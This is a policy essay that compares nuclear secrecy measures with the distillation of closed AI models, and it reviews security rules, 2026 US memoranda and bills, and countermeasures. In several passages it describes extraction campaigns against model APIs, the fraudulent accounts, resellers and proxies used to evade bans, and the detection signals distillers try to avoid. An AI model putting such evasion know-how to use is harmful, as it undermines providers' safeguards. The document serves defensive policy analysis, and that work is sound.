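A supplier of uranium enrichment faces much the same problem as a company that sells access to a closed model. It wants to sell enriched uranium without the customer learning how to build centrifuges. A "black box" arrangement is meant to solve this. The host country gets the enriched uranium, but only the supplier's staff have access to the technology.

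In Europe, a separate company, the Enrichment Technology Company, controls all the classified know-how behind the centrifuges that its owners, Urenco and the French company Areva, use in their plants, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes most of the countries that sell nuclear technology, has guidelines under which members should encourage buyers to accept supplier or multinational participation instead of purely national plants. The Turkish think tank EDAM (2012) reproduces these guidelines.

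The United States may use a black box in Saudi Arabia. The two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026, and it was expected to come into force in December, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, says it could allow enrichment up to 20 per cent. The deal also doesn't require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, and the extra inspections that replace it apply only to sites involved in the cooperation. A two-year study would come before any enrichment. Arms Control Today's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* reports that one option is a plant that the United States would build and operate. But President Trump has posted that there will be no enrichment, according to The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026).

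A black box protects the technology better than it protects the plant itself. A host government could expel the foreign staff and keep the machines, but the seizure would be obvious, and the government would then have to run and repair equipment it had not been taught to use. Past leaks of centrifuge secrets came through people. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took designs from a Dutch contractor that worked for Urenco, and Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them.

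A closed model's API is already a black box in this sense. But the arrangement works much better for centrifuges, because people can learn very little about how to build a centrifuge from the uranium it enriches.

### What a design is worth without the material

US law treats some nuclear information as dangerous in itself. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if they used only public sources. Zhang and Henderson describe two cases in *AI “Born Secret”?*. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Three years later a court temporarily stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from interviews and public material.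 The government argued that the danger came from presenting certain ideas together for the first time. It dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper published similar information.

The government had already tested how far a few people could get with public information. The National Security Archive (2025) has published records of the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore weapons laboratory ran from 1964 to 1967. Two physicists with new doctorates, later joined by a third, had to design a credible nuclear weapon using unclassified sources and the laboratory's computers. The work took about three person-years. A veteran weapons designer told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. The government still withholds the list of public works they consulted.

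The physicists could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because the laboratory worried that they might learn from a raised eyebrow whether an idea was good. A distiller gets such feedback openly when it asks a strong model to grade a weaker model's attempts.

But the Livermore team never built anything. In the experiment's cost estimate, plutonium was the main expense, with a plant costing about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people. James Frank, who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design. These three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

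Even a good design leaves out much of what a bomb-maker has to know. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied the knowledge and skills that people can't fully put into words, equations or diagrams. They argue that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover much of this knowledge. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

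This is compatible with the Livermore result. The three physicists knew that a bomb was possible, had two decades of published science to draw on, and only had to produce a design. The Soviet Union had a much better source, because spies such as Klaus Fuchs gave it details of the actual American bomb. Hirsch and Mathews estimate that this saved one or perhaps two years. Soviet scientists and engineers still had to produce the plutonium and learn to make the weapon.

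Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle to distillation. Much of what a language model can do is tacit, in that nobody could write down the rules for it, but a large set of worked examples can still pass some of it to a student model. The student then needs practice, which its developer can provide without hiring anyone who built the teacher model. A model also keeps its abilities after its designers retire, as long as someone keeps a copy of its weights.

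### How much of the contrast survives

The table compares the nuclear cases with a model's answers.

| Source of the leak | What leaks | To whom | How fast | Can anyone count it? | Does the recipient still need fissile material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent reactor fuel | Plutonium | The country that runs the reactor | Up to 12 kg a year at CIRUS | Yes | No, but it needs a plant to extract the plutonium |
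| Fallout from tests | Clues about the design | States that can collect samples | A little with each test | The tests, but not what rivals learn | Yes |
| Black-box enrichment | Very little know-how | The host country | Slowly, if at all | The uranium, but not the know-how | Yes, unless it seizes the plant |
| Design information | Ideas and calculations | Anyone who reads it | At once, on publication | No | Yes |
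| Tacit knowledge | Practical skill | Colleagues and trainees | Over years of working together | No | Yes |
| An AI model's answers | Examples for training | Any customer | With every query | The queries, but not the ability gained | No, but it needs a base model and chips |

Using nuclear material can also give something away. Spent fuel is a serious example, and it accumulates through ordinary trade, since a country that buys more reactor fuel ends up with more plutonium. Fallout from a weapons test is a different kind of example, because it gives away information without reducing anyone's stock of bombs or material beyond what the test used.

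But no nuclear case combines these features as distillation does. When trade increases a nuclear leak, the material leaked is a metal that inspectors can count and suppliers can take back. Nobody can count the other leaks, but they don't grow with sales of fuel or electricity, and the people who benefit from them still have to get fissile material. A distiller needs chips, which are also scarce, but it can rent them and has many lawful reasons to want them.

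The remaining contrast with fissile material is narrower than it first seemed, but it matters for security. Copying a model's ability leaves the original intact, so an inspector would find nothing missing. For example, an audit of Anthropic's stored weights after MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude would have found every number still there. The opportunity to copy also grows with every answer the owner sells.

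## What security rules cover, and what covering the serving interface would take

Most existing rules on AI security protect a model's weights and do little about distillation, which is training another model on the first one's answers. In 2026 the US government began to address distillation, mainly by advising American companies and threatening foreign ones with sanctions.

### Rules written for a file

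RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights ranks five security levels by the attacker each should stop. A company at the first level can keep out amateurs, and one at the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. But the report's recommendations don't cover misuse of legitimate APIs, so a company could reach the fifth level and still sell 13 million answers to a distiller.

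AI developers took a similar approach in their safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger precautions as their models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's levels. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to make weights harder to steal, and first applied it in May 2025. Companies have mostly dealt with distillation separately, as a breach of their terms of service.

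The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models promise to guard against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. A regulator could perhaps stretch "unauthorised access" to include fraudulent accounts, but the detailed measures cover the model weights and the people and software with access to them.

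The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But distillation could trigger the exemption. If a rival used a model's answers, collected through the serving interface, to help build a better model and then published its weights, the first developer would no longer have to guard the original's weights.

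California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. This requirement does not cover answering a customer's question, which transfers no weights. The law also requires developers to report certain safety incidents, but none of its categories covers a distillation campaign of any size.

A distilled model can itself fall under these laws if it is big enough, but both laws measure size by the computing used in training, which distillation reduces. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third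 of the EU's threshold and 3 per cent of California's.

The EU also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds very little. Generating 20 billion tokens with a teacher model that has 100 billion active parameters would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.04 per cent of the EU's threshold.

New York came closest to covering distilled models. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and to any model distilled from one of these using more than $5 million of computing. DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for V3 would have just exceeded that second threshold, but New York would also have had to show that V3 was distilled from a covered model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along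 California's lines, so the June clause is more useful as an example of how to write such a rule than as a guide to current New York law.

| Rule | Theft of weights | Extraction through queries | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Yes | No | No |
| Developers' own frameworks | Yes | Mostly left to terms of service | Only the developer's own |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Not in its detailed measures | Only if covered in their own right |
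| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | Only if covered in their own right |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes | Only access or misuse that could lead to critical harm | Yes, above $5 million of computing |

### What Washington did in 2026

On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In it, the government committed to tell American AI companies what it knows about distillers, help the companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). The memorandum created no penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticizes it for not specifying which legal powers the government would use and not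 addressing distillers' access to advanced chips.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) addressed both theft of the model file and distillation through the serving interface, but only for companies that want the government's help. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with those companies to protect the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The government could share intelligence about threats, help to vet staff, run joint exercises and strengthen the security of data centres.

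In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI made three recommendations to AI companies:

- **Detect distillers.** Companies should look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or an individual subscription with as much traffic as a large business.
- **Change the answers.** Companies should subtly alter what they send to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less.
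- **Share intelligence.** Model developers, cloud platforms and API resellers should compare records to find campaigns spread across several of them.

The second recommendation is the weakest. In the published tests, altered answers did little lasting damage to student models unless the provider also made its answers much worse. The agencies themselves warn that distillers check the quality of their data to spot countermeasures. A customer whom the provider wrongly suspects of distilling probably won't run such checks.

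The main bill on distillation is the U.S. House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced on 15 April. A House committee approved it 43–0 a week later. It would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and foreign sellers of fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers, and a committee of agencies would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The president could also freeze their property in the United States.

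As introduced, the bill defines a model extraction attack as unauthorised querying of a closed model to train or improve another one. The querying must also get round access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break a term of service that specifically forbids training on the outputs. An intruder who copied the weights file without querying the model would apparently fall outside this definition. The state laws, by contrast, cover the file but not the queries.

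The third condition worries Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill's aims. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) points out that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. She would limit the offence to account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list, and explicit protection for academic and security research.

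Her concern about research is justified. The bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign person, anywhere, who carries out such an attack. A doctoral student in Toronto who repeated the *s1* experiment in breach of a provider's terms would qualify, although the government might well leave the student alone. The definition doesn't cover American companies, so the bill would have no consequences for xAI, which Elon Musk has admitted partly distilled OpenAI's models.

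Congress had still not passed the bill in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, called for its passage and for Entity List sanctions. Hansen thinks that slowing Chinese developers would give American ones more time to make their models safe. As of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over the distillation allegations, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In a report published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), after a seven-month investigation, two House committees again recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

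The Entity List may not do much on its own. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Zhipu went on to build GLM-5.3 and, according to the American agencies, to distil American models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that other listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get round the restrictions. It recommends starting with the Entity List, then banning American cloud companies from selling training compute to the listed developers, and freezing the developers' assets if they still don't stop distilling.

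A separate bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define a distillation attack and write voluntary guidance on preventing one. Two members of the House introduced it in October. One of them, Pat Harrigan, said in an interview for *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he believes China can stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5 to 10 per cent of American spending, then overtake once the American market falters. That would be a ten- to twentyfold saving, more than Epoch AI thought distillation was likely to provide.

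Another proposal would restrict distilled models directly, though not the ones that American companies complain about. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models made by ten Chinese companies, and Zhou reports that the ban would extend to models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned much from Chinese open-weight models, so the Pentagon might have to work out whether the ban covers them. Officials enforcing the ban would need to know what a model was trained on, and the difficulty of finding that out is also the main obstacle to proving what Chinese developers took from Claude.

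### Sharing records between competitors

A distiller that spreads its requests over several providers looks smaller to each. Providers could find such campaigns more easily if they exchanged the internet addresses, payment details and prompt templates of accounts they have banned. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies share little about distillation because they aren't sure what antitrust law allows.

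The article's author thinks that courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of security data, but that cautious company lawyers will hold it back without official guidance. There is a good precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and Congress passed a law protecting such sharing the following year. The author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement about distillation. IAPS points out that the House bill doesn't address the antitrust problem or privacy law, which may also prevent companies from passing on customers' data.

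A shared blacklist could also shut out ordinary competitors, because building a competing model usually breaks a provider's terms too. A small American company that trained a coding model on one provider's answers might lose access to every leading model. Limiting the exchange to evidence of fraud, such as stolen payment cards and false identities, would avoid most of this problem and still cover the campaigns Anthropic has described.

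### Ways to cover the interface

#### Verified customers

A provider could require proof of identity before it grants heavy use, as a bank does before opening an account. Bans would then be more effective, because distillers could no longer replace lost accounts within hours. If identity checks had left only 250 accounts for the operators Anthropic linked to Alibaba, each account would have had to make about 2,560 exchanges a day instead of 26, a volume that would have been much easier to notice.

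The main objection is that providers would have to keep identity records alongside what customers ask, and people ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their governments. Someone in China who uses a foreign chatbot to read about banned subjects has good reason not to show a passport. The House bill partly allows for this, since it doesn't treat a service as a seller of fraudulent accounts just because it hides people's locations so that they can use the internet freely.

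A provider could reduce the harm by asking for identification only above a certain volume. Zhou reports that Anthropic's new detection system has a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If that rate applies per account, the system would flag fewer than 1,000 of every million honest customers. Asking those customers for identification would be much less intrusive than asking everyone.

#### Duties on resellers and cloud providers

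Checks by the model's owner are of limited use if a distiller can buy access from someone else. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe requests that arrive through cloud platforms and through aggregators, which resell access to many models and automatically obscure the user's identity. A grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" also helps Chinese users get around geographic restrictions. If one route closes, the distillers' software switches to another.

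The government could require every reseller to verify its customers and attach a stable, anonymous identifier to each customer's requests. The model's owner would then see that 10,000 requests came from one customer without learning the customer's name. This seems the most valuable addition to current practice, because it would let the owner's existing detection systems work on traffic they can't currently separate by customer.

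The burden would fall most heavily on small aggregators, which help customers compare models and switch between them. Some might close, leaving customers more dependent on the largest cloud companies. Industry groups have complained about the House bill's cost to cloud providers. An American rule also couldn't directly bind a transfer station in Shenzhen, although the provider could cut off the resellers that supply it.

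A distiller can also avoid the interface altogether by buying other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says this route is hard to stop. The House committees found that American firms are helping supply the data that trains Chinese models. A rule against selling transcripts to foreign developers would address some of this, but enforcing it would mean policing ordinary data sales.

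#### Export controls on remote access

The US government could treat access to a powerful model as an export and require providers to get a licence to serve customers in certain countries. The rule would bind every American provider, so a careful company wouldn't lose customers to less careful American competitors.

The Commerce Department's June restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models came close to this and showed the main risk. If a provider can't reliably separate permitted customers from forbidden ones, the safest way to comply is to disable the model for everyone, as Anthropic did. That also cuts off researchers and companies in allied countries, and Chinese open-weight models would then be an obvious substitute.

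Controls on remote access to chips would restrict the training half of distillation, since a distiller needs chips to train the student model. IAPS wants the Commerce Department to consider distillers that rent American chips in data centres outside China. Such a rule would not require anyone to read customers' questions to a chatbot. But Chinese developers could use non-American cloud companies or smuggled chips, and fine-tuning on a few thousand traces takes too little computing power for the rule to stop it.

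#### Limits on which abilities each customer gets

A provider can reserve its models' most dangerous abilities for vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos and OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cyber features. Ordinary customers don't get answers that draw on those abilities, so the provider doesn't have to judge on each request whether the customer is honest or a distiller. This suits the safety argument, which concerns only a few skills.

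Security researchers and hospitals without the right connections may lose access to tools they could use for defence. The provider also gains considerable power over who can compete or do research. A public body could hear appeals and reserve places for universities, as long as the number of vetted users stayed small enough to monitor. Rivals can still develop a withheld skill themselves, as happened with GLM-5.3 within about five months.

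| Measure | What it mainly makes harder | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verified customers | Replacing banned accounts | People with reason to stay anonymous |
| Shared records | Spreading a campaign across providers | Small competitors that end up on a blacklist |
| Duties on resellers | Hiding behind a middleman | Small aggregators |
| Export controls on access | Buying from a careless provider | Foreign researchers and companies |
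| Restricted abilities | Copying a dangerous skill | Defenders and researchers without approval |

A minimum standard could require providers to verify customers who exceed a volume limit, and could place duties on resellers. Both measures address the fraud that Anthropic describes, and neither requires a provider to make its answers worse. Rules could also require providers to restrict the few skills that would help someone cause mass harm. Export controls on ordinary access would be harder to justify, because little is known about how much Chinese developers have gained from it.

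### What rival states could still share

Rival states have cooperated on nuclear security because none of them wants a terrorist group to get fissile material. In 2018 the United States and China helped Nigeria convert a Chinese-supplied research reactor to low-enriched fuel, and the highly enriched uranium went back to China. The United States and China already had nuclear weapons, so neither gave up an advantage over the other.

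The United States and China have no such easy common interest in preventing distillation, because the American government accuses Chinese companies of the theft. The American agencies say that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) read NSTM-4 as the start of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress.

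China has threatened countermeasures. Just Security's article on sanctions points out that American AI companies do little business in China, so restricting them there would achieve little. China could retaliate more effectively by limiting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before, because the United States has hardly any capacity of its own to separate heavy rare earths.

The article calls for the United States to ease its pressure if Chinese developers make verifiable commitments to stop. Verification would be difficult because a developer can't easily prove that it didn't train on something. It could open its training data to inspectors, but that data is among its most valuable secrets. American companies would also have to let someone compare that data with their records of Claude's or GPT's answers, which contain customers' private conversations.

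Watermarks might allow a partial check without inspectors, because Anthropic could test a Chinese model's published weights for traces of Claude's watermarked text. But the method is unproven on large models, and Beijing would have little reason to trust a test that only the accuser could run. The two sides could agree on a neutral laboratory to hold the watermark's secret key, but the laboratory could then also help someone evade the test.

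#### Criminal groups

Cooperation against criminals is more promising. The House committees describe break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made, open-source tool for AI-assisted hacking that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees treat this as a warning about Chinese AI, but criminals could use the same tool against Chinese banks.

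The two governments could exchange technical details of such attacks, including the addresses of the attacker's servers and the software flaws the attacker used. This would reveal little about how either country trains its models. They could also warn each other about new ways of getting a model to help with a biological weapon, ideally telling the affected developer first so it could fix the problem.

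Methods for catching fraudulent accounts are harder to share. The signals that expose a criminal's accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing, also expose a distiller's. An American company that explained its detection system to Chinese police would risk Chinese developers learning how to avoid it. The company could instead hand over a list of accounts tied to a particular fraud without explaining how it found them. In return, Chinese investigators would have to reveal who runs the transfer stations, which might implicate Chinese AI companies.

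Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, said in April that the United States would be "very, very careful" about sharing AI technology with its partners (Defense One, 2026). Maldonado wants common rules with Britain, Japan, Canada and France, because a distiller can route requests through almost any country. These governments have no obvious reason to protect distillers, so cooperation against account sellers should be easier with them than with China.

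China's interests may also change. Its commerce ministry already says that many American companies distil Chinese models, and the House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A Chinese developer that kept its best weights secret and sold only the model's answers would have the same problem as Anthropic. Both governments might then accept a rule against using false identities to train on closed models, provided it applied to American companies too. The House bill protects only models with American owners, so it would have to be changed to serve as the basis for such a rule.

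Sanctions could accidentally cut off safety discussions. Just Security's article on sanctions proposes that any Entity List order exempt these discussions, so that American experts could still talk to a listed developer about AI risks. The exemption would matter for a company like Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 model has cyber skills and weak safeguards.
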